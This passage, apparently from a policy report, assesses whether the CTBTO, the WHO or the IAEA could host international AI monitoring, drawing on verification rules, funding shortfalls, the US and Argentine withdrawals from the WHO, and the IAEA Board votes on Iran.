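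The CTBTO came out of the dispute fairly well, since both governments treated it as a source worth citing. The United States built its case partly on data from Makanchi, a station in the CTBTO's International Monitoring System, while China quoted the organization's head. But the readings could not settle the dispute, and the CTBTO had no right to inspect the site.

A host for AI monitoring could easily end up in the same position. Suppose instruments record a jump in power use at a data centre. One government calls it a forbidden training run, and the other says engineers were testing new equipment. If the host can only publish the readings, each side will quote whatever helps its case.

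### What a treaty in force would have allowed

With the treaty in force, both China and the United States would be parties, since neither can be missing from the 44. The United States could then have used a procedure with strict deadlines:

1. It asks China for an explanation, either directly or through the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected member states. China has 48 hours to reply.
2. It can also request an on-site inspection. In support it may use data from the monitoring network, information that it has lawfully gathered itself, or both.
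3. The Council votes on the request within 96 hours of receiving it. At least 30 of the 51 members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.
4. If the Council approves, inspectors arrive within six days of the request. China may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with a test, but it may not keep the inspectors out.
5. They can search up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 60 days, or 130 with an extension. To drill for samples underground they need a further majority vote in the Council.

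The inspectors then report what they found, and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. The Council can take the matter to the UN.

Finding 30 votes against China would be hard. The treaty gives ten of the Council's seats to North America and Western Europe and seven to Eastern Europe. Russia might well hold one of those 17 seats, but even if all 17 members backed an American request, the United States would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, not to criticise China at the NPT conference because of American claims. These states might be readier to approve an inspection, since its purpose is only to establish facts, but few governments vote lightly to send inspectors into a major power.

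Timing would be another problem. Argon-37, a radioactive gas that inspectors look for after an underground explosion, has a half-life of 35 days. The United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, when no argon-37 would have been left to find. Inspectors could still have looked for a cavity or disturbed ground, but only if they knew where to search. The treaty also limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across, so a single inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's coordinates.

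This procedure would therefore have been useful mainly in the summer of 2020. But even then the prospect of an inspection might have deterred a test. If China did not carry one out, it would have had a way to show this, whereas at present it can only deny the charge.

An AI inspectorate would need to act even faster. A data centre operator can delete the records of a training run in minutes, so a right to inspect after several days would be of little use unless on-site instruments had already stored the evidence securely.

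### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The agency has nevertheless built most of its network. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the planned 321 stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories. Another eight stations were complete and awaiting certification. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira credit the network with detecting all six North Korean nuclear tests.

The CTBTO also works inside countries that have not ratified the treaty. In 2025 it certified the new station in China and made maintenance visits to two other Chinese stations that sample the air for radioactive traces. The United States voted against the UN resolution that year, but the CTBTO lists it among 13 states that gave voluntary money or help in kind, so American officials evidently value the monitoring even if they dislike the treaty.

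The European Leadership Network argues that the treaty has restrained governments even without entering into force, by making tests politically damaging. No country except North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. According to the same paper, the United States and Russia have data from hundreds of past tests and can now rely largely on simulations, so they would gain little from more explosions. But other states had more to gain from testing and also held back, which suggests the treaty had some effect.

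The network rests on cooperation more than on legal obligation. Of the 89 states that host its facilities, 50 have signed an agreement with the commission covering matters such as access and customs duties, and only 42 of those agreements are in force. In the 47 host states without an agreement in force, the commission depends on looser arrangements, but it has still built and repaired equipment in most of them.

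AI monitoring could start in the same way, with governments accepting instruments before any treaty obliged them to, but they would be giving up more secrecy. A seismic station in Wyoming records explosions and earthquakes all over the world, so it helps the United States watch other countries while revealing little about the United States itself. An instrument in an American data centre would mainly record what one American company was doing. States have accepted CTBTO stations for thirty years partly because the stations expose few of their secrets, and the goodwill the CTBTO has earned may not extend to more intrusive equipment.

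### The agency's finances

The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was $139.3 million. The organization budgets partly in dollars and partly in euros, and this total counts one euro as one dollar. The signatories approved the same nominal amount for 2026, so inflation will reduce its real value.

Collecting the money is getting harder. Members had paid 95.4% of the dollar part of their 2024 contributions by the end of that year, but only 84.3% of the dollar part for 2025 by the end of 2025. The share paid of the euro part fell from 93.4% to 83.5%. At the 2025 rates, the shortfall across the whole budget would be a little over $20 million. Only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full, but the number of debtors matters less than how much each owes, and late payment by a single major contributor could account for the whole drop.

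The first stations are wearing out. The agency has put off replacing major equipment but warns that it cannot keep running it past its useful life. It had a surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023, and members gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it. Most of that $12.4 million went towards maintaining the stations. The CTBTO is solvent but has no spare money for instruments in data centres, so any AI work would need separate funding.

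In May 2007 the United States lost its vote in the commission because it had not paid its dues. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the country owed $38 million and had been responsible for nearly a quarter of an annual budget of about $100 million. Since 2002 it had also withheld about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections, because the George W. Bush administration doubted that they would work. The United States would have needed these inspections to pursue its charge against China.

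Losing its vote had little effect on the United States. It still received data from the stations, as every signatory is entitled to, and most of the political appointees who dealt with the matter seemed unconcerned. Intelligence officials were more concerned. They wanted stations in China and Iran, where the United States could not place its own, and they wanted Americans on the staff, which the commission would not allow until the United States paid. The United States later paid enough to get its vote back.

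This suggests that a large contributor can fall years behind on its payments without leaving, and may come back because its own officials want the data. The penalty for not paying is slight if members in arrears still receive everything. An AI monitoring scheme could avoid this weakness by suspending access to the data as well as the vote, but it would then be less useful for reassuring rivals, since readings can't reassure a country that isn't allowed to see them.

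### Whether a preparatory body can take on AI work

The signatories set up the commission through a resolution they adopted on 19 November 1996. Its mandate is to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. The CTBTO says this work has two main parts, getting the verification system ready and promoting signature and ratification, neither of which includes overseeing AI.

International organizations have only the powers their members give them and any others they need to carry out their assigned tasks. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in July 1996, when it refused to answer a question from the WHO on the legality of using nuclear weapons because the question lay outside the agency's field. A government that did not want the CTBTO measuring its data centres' power use could make much the same argument.

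The commission has taken on one extra job without any amendment to the treaty. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, it began sending data from its stations to tsunami warning centres, and in 2025 it concluded new agreements to do so with Cuba and Peru. It was only passing on data it already collected, for a purpose that hardly any government would oppose. The tsunami work is a good precedent for putting existing data to other uses, but a weak one for AI monitoring, an unfamiliar field that would need new instruments, different experts and access to private buildings.

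The treaty cannot be amended until it enters into force, and Article VII allows only states that are party to it to propose amendments. An amendment would need the support of a majority of all parties, and any one party, including the United States or China, could block it by voting against it.

The signatories could instead give the commission a further task by adopting a new resolution, which is how they created it. That would probably be lawful, particularly if they acted by consensus. The commission's rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when consensus fails, but outvoting the United States or China on AI would defeat the purpose. A resolution would also only authorize the commission to do the work, without obliging any government to let instruments into a data centre or hand over a company's records.

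A separate AI agreement looks like the safer route. Under it, the AI powers would accept obligations to one another and pay the CTBTO's secretariat to run some of the systems, such as a secure network that collects readings and sends the same figures to every participant. The test ban treaty's signatories would still have to approve this use of the staff, but the obligations would not come from that treaty. India and other states that never signed it could join the AI agreement without changing their position on nuclear testing.

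Such an arrangement would have to provide for the commission's replacement. If the treaty enters into force, a permanent organization will take over, and the treaty limits that organization to the test ban, so the AI work would need a new legal host. This is hardly urgent while nine ratifications are missing, but the drafters could cover it with a short clause on transferring the staff and equipment.

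So the commission could lawfully provide a technical service if the signatories approved and outside funders paid for it. It is much less likely to inspect computing sites. The commission employs 33 people to prepare for on-site inspections and planned a large practice exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014, but it has no right to inspect even a suspected nuclear test site until the treaty enters into force.

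## The WHO and the loss of its largest funder

The WHO has two advantages over the CTBTO. Its founding treaty is in force, and its rules on reporting outbreaks bind nearly every government. But in January 2026 the United States, its largest funder, declared that it had left, and Argentina did the same in March. The WHO has not accepted either departure as legally complete, so it may formally still have 194 members, although both governments no longer consider themselves members.

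### A constitution without an exit clause

The governments that drafted the WHO Constitution in 1946 deliberately left out a right to withdraw. Steven Solomon, the WHO's legal officer, told journalists in January 2026 that the drafters wanted a universal organization because disease spreads across borders (Cullinan, 2026, *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*). The drafters made one exception in a separate declaration, which allows a member to leave if the others amend the Constitution in a way it cannot accept.

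The US Congress did not want the country to join on those terms. When it authorised membership in June 1948, it reserved the right for the United States to leave on one year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations in full for the WHO's "current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly accepted this unanimously, which gave the United States a right that no other member has. According to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026), the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained in 1947 that the payment rule would keep an American exit from abruptly upsetting the WHO's finances.

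In 1949 and 1950 the Soviet Union and six allied governments announced that they were leaving, although they had no right to withdraw. The WHO did not accept the withdrawals and treated them as "inactive members". When countries from the group came back a few years later, the Assembly let them pay a fraction of their missed dues and did not make them reapply.

### The American withdrawal

Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but President Joe Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before the one-year notice period ended. Trump signed a new withdrawal order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Two days later the United States notified the UN. It also stopped paying the WHO and began to withdraw its staff. On 22 January 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. declared the withdrawal complete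 in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*.

By then the United States owed the WHO $260.6 million, half of it for 2024 and half for 2025. Fletcher (2026) points out in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* that Biden's government had left the 2024 bill unpaid. Just Security gives a figure of only about $133 million, probably because the WHO bills large contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, and this figure covers only the dollars.

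The legal effect of this debt is disputed. In a report to the Executive Board in January 2026, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked whether the "current fiscal year" was the year of the notice or the year of the exit. He also asked whether the United States had to pay before it could leave, or could leave and still owe the money. Just Security argues that the United States had to pay first and is therefore still a member. Israel told the Board that disputes about other issues did not affect the right to withdraw.

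The Board took no position on the American exit in February. Israel was the only one of the Board's 34 members to speak about it, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). China, which was not on the Board, said it was astonished by the silence and insisted that members "cannot enter or exit at their will".

In May the Assembly met without an American delegation for the first time. One of its two main committees agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called this technical decision "consequential" in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). He took it to mean that the WHO had not accepted the withdrawal and still counted the United States as a member until it paid.

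### Argentina's withdrawal

Argentina had reserved no right to leave the WHO. President Javier Milei's government accused the organization of basing its pandemic advice on political interests. To withdraw, it relied instead on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for how states make and end treaties. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must also give twelve months' notice.

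Argentina gave the notice, so the dispute is about what the drafters intended. Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026) explains that they discussed withdrawal and seem to have wanted to allow it only after an unacceptable amendment. Argentina and several other members replied that every state has a sovereign right to decide which organizations it belongs to. The drafting history makes the WHO's case the stronger one, but no court has ruled on it.

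The UN's chief lawyer declined to decide whether the withdrawal notice was valid and left the matter to the Assembly, according to WHO's *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025). Tedros advised members in January 2026 that the notice "should not be accepted as effective". In February the Executive Board went against this advice and sent the Assembly a draft by Argentina and Israel acknowledging the withdrawal. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Argentina* that no member objected, but that Australia and Switzerland wanted more legal analysis first.

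When the Assembly discussed the question on 22 May, Paraguay proposed recognising the exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave Argentina's status vague. After a day of negotiation they agreed on a text that noted Argentina's letter, welcomed its future cooperation and stated that no further action was desirable "at this stage". Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*, reads the text as a refusal to recognise the exit. This fits the wording better than the account in Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026), which overstates the text by describing it as formal acknowledgement of the withdrawal.

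Argentina has kept the parts of the system it finds useful. It promised to keep following the International Health Regulations, and it remains in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). PAHO is older than the WHO and has its own members and budget, but it also serves as the WHO's office for the Americas.

An outbreak soon tested this arrangement. The cruise ship *MV Hondius* left the Argentine port of Ushuaia on 1 April 2026 with about 150 people of 23 nationalities on board, and hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents, broke out during the voyage. Think Global Health (2026) found it unclear whether Argentina had to notify PAHO or the WHO, and whether the WHO's emergency procedures applied to a country in its position. An AI alert system with members that had partly withdrawn could face the same confusion and might have only hours to resolve it.

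### How firmly an agency can hold its members

Both cases suggest that an agency has little legal power over its members, even when its constitution gives them no right to leave. The WHO could refuse to recognise the American exit, but it could not make the United States attend, pay or share information. It can suspend a member's vote, but that hardly matters to a government that has stopped sending delegates. The penalty works better on governments that want to stay. Iran, for example, was $3.29 million in arrears before the May Assembly and paid enough to keep its vote.

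The United States stopped paying the WHO as soon as it gave notice, so the notice period did not protect the agency's budget. An AI agreement could protect its agency by having each member deposit a year's dues in advance, which the agency would keep if the member stopped paying. It could also require members to leave monitoring instruments running until the notice expired. A government could still switch the instruments off, but it could not do so secretly.

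The WHO's refusal to recognise exits makes it easier for a country to return. A later American or Argentine government could do what the Soviet bloc countries did and resume work in Geneva without joining again. The same vagueness about who is still a member would be more harmful in an agreement to limit AI, because a government that holds back its own developers in return for a rival's promise to do the same needs to know whether the rival is still bound. Its negotiators would do better to include an explicit exit clause that makes leaving slow and visible.

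### The WHO's finances since the exit

The United States gave the WHO $1.284 billion in 2022–23, roughly a sixth of its income. For 2024–25 it was due to give $750.9 million: $260.6 million in assessed contributions and $490.3 million in voluntary contributions promised under Biden. The WHO would not tell Cullinan how much of the voluntary money had arrived. In January 2026, Rubio and Kennedy said that all American funding had ceased.

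The 1948 condition would have protected only part of this income even if the United States had honoured it. The condition covers assessed contributions but not voluntary ones, and assessed contributions were about a third of the 2024–25 total.

The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, about a quarter, and reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). The American exit was the main cause, but other donors also cut their contributions. In January 2026 the WHO still lacked $1.05 billion of the smaller budget, although Tedros told reporters that the finances had stabilised.

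Nobody has replaced the American money. China is now the largest assessed contributor, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Its dues for 2024–25 were $181 million (Jackson, *U.S. Withdrawal from WHO*, 2026), or about 70% of the American bill. Early in 2025 China opposed a plan to raise every member's dues by 20%.

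At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, Chinese Vice Premier Liu Guozhong pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. That is less than a sixth of what the United States gave annually in 2022–23. Seventeen months later, 林 could find no record of any payment. This does not prove that China has paid nothing, because payments can take time to appear in public accounts and the article was published on a Taiwanese news site, which had little reason to present Beijing favorably. But the WHO clearly could not plan on the money.

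Members agreed in 2022 to raise assessed contributions to half of the WHO's budget by 2031. This should make the WHO less dependent on donors' wishes, but it will not help if a large member refuses to pay its dues. An AI programme inside the WHO would face the same risk. It would be safer for the states that want AI alerts to fund the programme separately, though this would give them more influence over the system.

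### The American complaints and the WHO's reply

*United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the CDC, the US national public health agency, lists the government's three official reasons for leaving: the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show that it was independent of political influence from its member states. Trump had also complained of unfair funding practices in his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)* (2025).

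The CDC accused the WHO of declaring the COVID-19 emergency too late, praising China despite signs that it was suppressing information, and playing down airborne spread and spread by people without symptoms. The WHO replied that it had asked China for information on 31 December 2019, as soon as it received the first reports. When it declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths, according to UN News' *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in detailed rebuttal* (2026).

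The WHO can defend its timing better than its treatment of China. The WHO raised its highest formal alarm before most countries had a case, and many governments then did little for weeks. But Tedros publicly praised China's openness that January, and the WHO was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. Peter Singer, a former adviser to Tedros, thinks the WHO's decisions damaged trust even where they were scientifically defensible. He wants the WHO to assign people to argue against its conclusions before it announces them.

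This complaint would apply fully to AI alerts. The WHO had to get its early information from the government with the most to hide, and it had reason to fear losing access if it criticized that government publicly. An AI host would depend on Washington or Beijing in the same way after an incident at one of their companies. It could reduce this dependence by taking reports directly from developers, independent researchers and victims, but its staff would still hesitate to contradict a government whose cooperation they needed.

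**Failure to reform.** The CDC argued that the WHO had done nothing meaningful about political influence, weak governance or poor coordination since the pandemic. The WHO cited several reviews of its performance and the changes it had made in response. Members had also amended the health regulations and adopted a new Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, so there had been some change. A new AI unit could have its own rules and avoid some of the WHO's old habits. Many governments would still have to agree to change those rules, and AI would probably change faster than they could agree.

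**The influence of member states.** Rubio and Kennedy accused the WHO of following an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". The WHO rejected this and described itself as impartial. Member states are supposed to direct intergovernmental organizations, so some of the accusation would apply to any of them. China does have influence at the WHO, most visibly in Taiwan's exclusion, but the United States, historically the largest funder, has also had plenty.

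The American exit has made this problem worse. China now pays the largest dues and, according to 林, has nominated one of its health officials, Song Li, to be the next Director-General. The Assembly will choose in May 2027, when the United States may have no vote. American officials would be even less willing to send reports about their leading AI companies to a WHO with a Chinese head.

The complaint about money would be the easiest to settle in an AI agreement, because the parties could set their own shares instead of copying the WHO's. The United States and China could, for example, pay equal amounts.

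### Outbreak reporting and the rejected amendments

The International Health Regulations are the model for AI incident alerts and, for now, the only binding global rules in force against the spread of disease between countries, according to EJIL: Talk!, a blog on international law. They took their present form in 2005, after the SARS outbreak exposed the weaknesses of older rules that covered only a few named diseases.

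When national officials learn of a worrying outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. If the WHO hears of the outbreak from someone else, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. When a government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. In the most serious cases, the Director-General can declare an international emergency and recommend measures after consulting an expert committee. The recommendations are not binding, and the regulations contain no penalties.

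The first three questions would suit AI incidents with little change. The fourth is a reminder that governments hide outbreaks because an honest report may lead other countries to cancel flights or stop buying food. A government that reported a dangerous fault in an American model could likewise expect other countries to ban the model. An AI alert system might get more reports if its members first agreed on limits to such bans.

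The Assembly adopted amendments to the regulations by consensus in 2024, when the United States was still taking part. According to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), they created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". They also added provisions on fair access to medical products. Under the WHO's opt-out rule, the amendments would bind every government that did not reject them by 19 July 2025.

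The United States rejected the amendments the day before. In a statement published by HHS, the US health department, Kennedy and Rubio argued that the amendments gave the WHO too much influence over American policy, threatened free speech and privacy, and did nothing about Chinese influence and censorship. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) went further and claimed that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. This is false, because the WHO's recommendations remained non-binding under the amendments. The rejection is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the WHO was slow to declare a pandemic, since the regulations had no such category in 2020 and the amendments added one.

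Italy also rejected the amendments, but they took effect for most other countries in September 2025. The United States had rejected only the amendments, so it still seems to be bound by the older text. Völkerrechtsblog leaves open whether it would still be bound after withdrawing from the WHO. It could be, since the Holy See follows the regulations without being a WHO member. HHS warned that the amendments would have bound the United States "regardless of our withdrawal", which makes sense only if the regulations can apply to a country outside the WHO.

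This is a useful precedent for AI because it suggests that a country could join an alert system without joining the agency that runs it. The opt-out rule is also useful because it made the amendments binding in little more than a year, whereas the test ban treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs after three decades. But the rule cannot bind a government that objects, and the United States stayed out just by sending a letter.

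The WHO could not simply write similar regulations for AI. Its Constitution allows the Assembly to adopt binding regulations only on certain health subjects, such as the spread of disease and the safety of medicines. The existing regulations would cover an outbreak caused with an AI system's help, but not an AI-assisted attack on a bank or power grid. To cover such attacks, members would have to amend the Constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then acceptance by two thirds of all members. Any member that could not accept the change could invoke the drafters' 1946 declaration and leave. A separate AI agreement that used the WHO only to pass on messages would avoid both problems, though governments would still need to sign it.

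### Remaining contact and the chances of a return

The two official statements of 22 January 2026 differ on how much contact the United States would keep with the WHO. The CDC limited contact to completing the withdrawal, while Rubio and Kennedy also allowed it to protect Americans' health, which leaves room for some technical work. American scientists helped choose the strains for the seasonal flu vaccine at a WHO meeting in 2025, about a month after Trump's order, and a senior health official told reporters that limited work of this kind might continue in 2026, according to Fletcher. So the administration may tolerate an exchange that clearly benefits Americans and imposes no obligations. An AI alert channel might qualify if engineers ran it and the United States could leave at any time, but it could not force anyone to report an embarrassing incident.

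The United States also remains a member of PAHO, although by February 2026 it owed PAHO $136.5 million, including that year's dues. Samantaroy's *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (2026) reports that in September the administration proposed to end US funding for PAHO. Dominican Republic Post's *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (2026) reports that in July the administration released $600 million for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, while cutting the WHO off from the alliance's money. The administration has also signed about 15 health agreements directly with other governments, mostly in Africa. It is evidently still willing to fund some global health work that does not go through the WHO.

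The United States is very unlikely to return under Trump. Rubio and Kennedy called the WHO "beyond repair". In October 2026, the United States, Argentina and Israel were the only countries to reject a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics, which 153 countries supported, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026). The next president takes office in January 2029 and could quickly reverse the withdrawal, as Biden did in 2021. The WHO has strong reasons to make a return easy and would probably accept a repayment plan, but Congress would have to approve the money, and the amount owed grows each year.

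Even then, other governments could not be sure that the United States would stay. It has given notice twice in five years, both times under the same president, and a future Republican administration might do so again. Governments planning an alert system at the WHO would therefore have to design it to work without American reports until at least 2029, and to keep working if the United States later rejoined and left again.

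## The IAEA and its divided Board

The United States and China, the two members an AI inspectorate would need most, both sit on the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors. But the Board is divided when it has to act on what inspectors find. Between June 2024 and September 2026 it passed six resolutions against Iran over its nuclear programme. Russia and China voted against all six, and Iran met none of the resolutions' main demands.

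### How the 35 seats are filled

Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next one. Ten of these seats go to the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The other three go to the leading nuclear states in regions not represented among the ten, which in practice are Latin America, Africa, and South-East Asia and the Pacific. The General Conference elects the remaining 22 members for two-year terms, 11 each year. Regional groups usually agree in advance whose turn it is.

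Poorer countries disliked this system from the start. In the 1956 negotiations, India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation" for the atomic age, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board based on the agency's archives. The United States itself spoke in 1969 of "11 de facto permanent members". More recently, Iran has complained that this group perpetuates itself. The complaint is fair, because the outgoing Board designates the group's members and the ranking of nuclear states changes slowly.

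Eight of the thirteen AI powers in the membership table above sit on the Board almost permanently: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India. South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have to wait their turn for an elected seat. Israel cannot stand for election because no regional group has admitted it, and Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

Nuclear capability is a poor basis for choosing who should oversee AI, although it happens to fit somewhat because large industrial economies tend to have both reactors and data centres. Australia and South Africa have near-permanent seats on the Board without being central to the AI industry, while South Korea, whose companies make most of the memory for AI chips, can be off it for years.

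### The enlargement that never took effect

In October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to the Statute that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected. It is still not in force because two thirds of all members must first accept it. By 2025, 68 states had accepted it and 120 were needed. The IAEA's legal office points out that the number needed rises as the agency gains members.

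Acceptances of the amendment rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year. The number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or about 1.3 a year. At these rates the amendment would never take effect.

It also depends on a list that assigns every member to a region, which 90% of those voting must approve in both the Board and the General Conference. The threshold was set high to satisfy Arab governments, which did not want Israel placed in their region before there was peace in the Middle East. Mayhew counts 12 members that still belong to no region and so cannot be elected. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join a region, and the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

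The agency would almost certainly need an amendment to inspect data centres as one of its own tasks too, because the Statute limits it to atomic energy. The amendment would require the same two-thirds acceptance, but not the list of regions. Members have completed three amendments since 1957, all about the size of the Board, and each took between one and a half and five years. The agency was smaller then, and none of the three gave it power over a new industry.

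### Voting in Vienna and the veto in New York

Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. The budget and a few other matters need a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority of those voting decides almost everything else, including whether a state has broken its safeguards obligations. Abstentions do not count.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board cannot impose economic sanctions, but it can stop the agency's technical aid to the state or recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's privileges as a member, which requires a two-thirds vote of the Conference.

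The Security Council can impose consequences, but a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. China can therefore lose a vote on the IAEA Board and then veto any consequences in the Security Council, and the United States could do the same.

The procedure worked better when the permanent members agreed. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Council by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour. That year the Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at high levels, in a bomb. It imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

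The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015 suspended those sanctions and included a way round the veto. Any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could help bring sanctions back but could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and Russia and China have refused to recognise the result. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the procedure, but it existed only because Russia and China had agreed to its use against Iran. Neither the United States nor China would readily accept a version that could be used against itself.

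### Six votes on Iran

The dispute behind the votes began when inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran denies having had one.

The Board votes behind closed doors, so the vote counts come from diplomats. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) and *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) report the 2024 counts. The later counts are from DW for June 2025, Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) for November 2025, Newsday for June 2026, and Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) for September 2026.

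| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Russia, China | Told Iran to explain the traces and readmit barred inspectors |
| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso | Ordered a full report on undeclared material |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso | Found Iran in non-compliance |
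| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Russia, China, Niger | Demanded access and an account of the enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Russia, China, Niger | Repeated the demand as "essential and urgent" |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia, China, Niger | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

All six motions would have passed even if every abstaining state had voted against them. At most one other state joined Russia and China in voting against each motion, and any that did was a West African military government with close ties to Moscow.

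Support for the Western position varied. A similar resolution won 26 votes in November 2022, more than in 2024, although the Board's membership changed in between. The last three votes are easier to compare because the same Board cast all of them. Between November 2025 and September 2026, yes votes rose by four and abstentions fell by four, which suggests that Iran's continued refusal persuaded some undecided governments.

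The AI powers split over the June 2025 finding against Iran. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supported it, China and Russia opposed it, and India abstained, according to the list of voters in *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025).

The process was slow. The agency had been asking about the traces since at least 2019, so it took six years to reach a finding of non-compliance and another 15 months to refer the case to the Council, which Murphy explains required a separate resolution. A developer could train several generations of AI models in that time.

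### The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

On 13 June 2025, the day after the finding of non-compliance, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States soon joined. Some of the targets were enrichment plants under IAEA safeguards, where the agency says its inspectors had checked the uranium days before. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment site at Esfahan on the day the bombing began. Months later the agency still did not know exactly where that site was.

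Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors back into undamaged facilities, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a process for inspectors to return to the damaged sites. Iran formally ended that agreement after the November resolution, though Davenport notes that it had already called the agreement void and had done nothing to carry it out.

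A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. On 10 June, the Board repeated its demand for access a few hours after the United States launched airstrikes on Iran. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in September that bombing had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. That is a reasonable excuse for keeping inspectors out of a site under fire, but it does not explain why Iran has failed even to supply a written account of its uranium.

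Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Enriching it to the roughly 90% used in weapons would take little further work and yield enough for ten bombs. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site but cannot verify this.

The September referral changed little. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would stop the Council from acting (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). When the Council met on 27 October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking Iran for access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November Najafi again rejected unlimited inspections and said that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Iran's state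 broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

The votes harmed inspectors' access somewhat. Iran answered the November 2024 resolution by starting up more advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the June 2025 resolution by announcing a new enrichment site. But inspectors could still measure its declared stockpile after each vote. They lost that ability because of the bombing and Iran's response to it.

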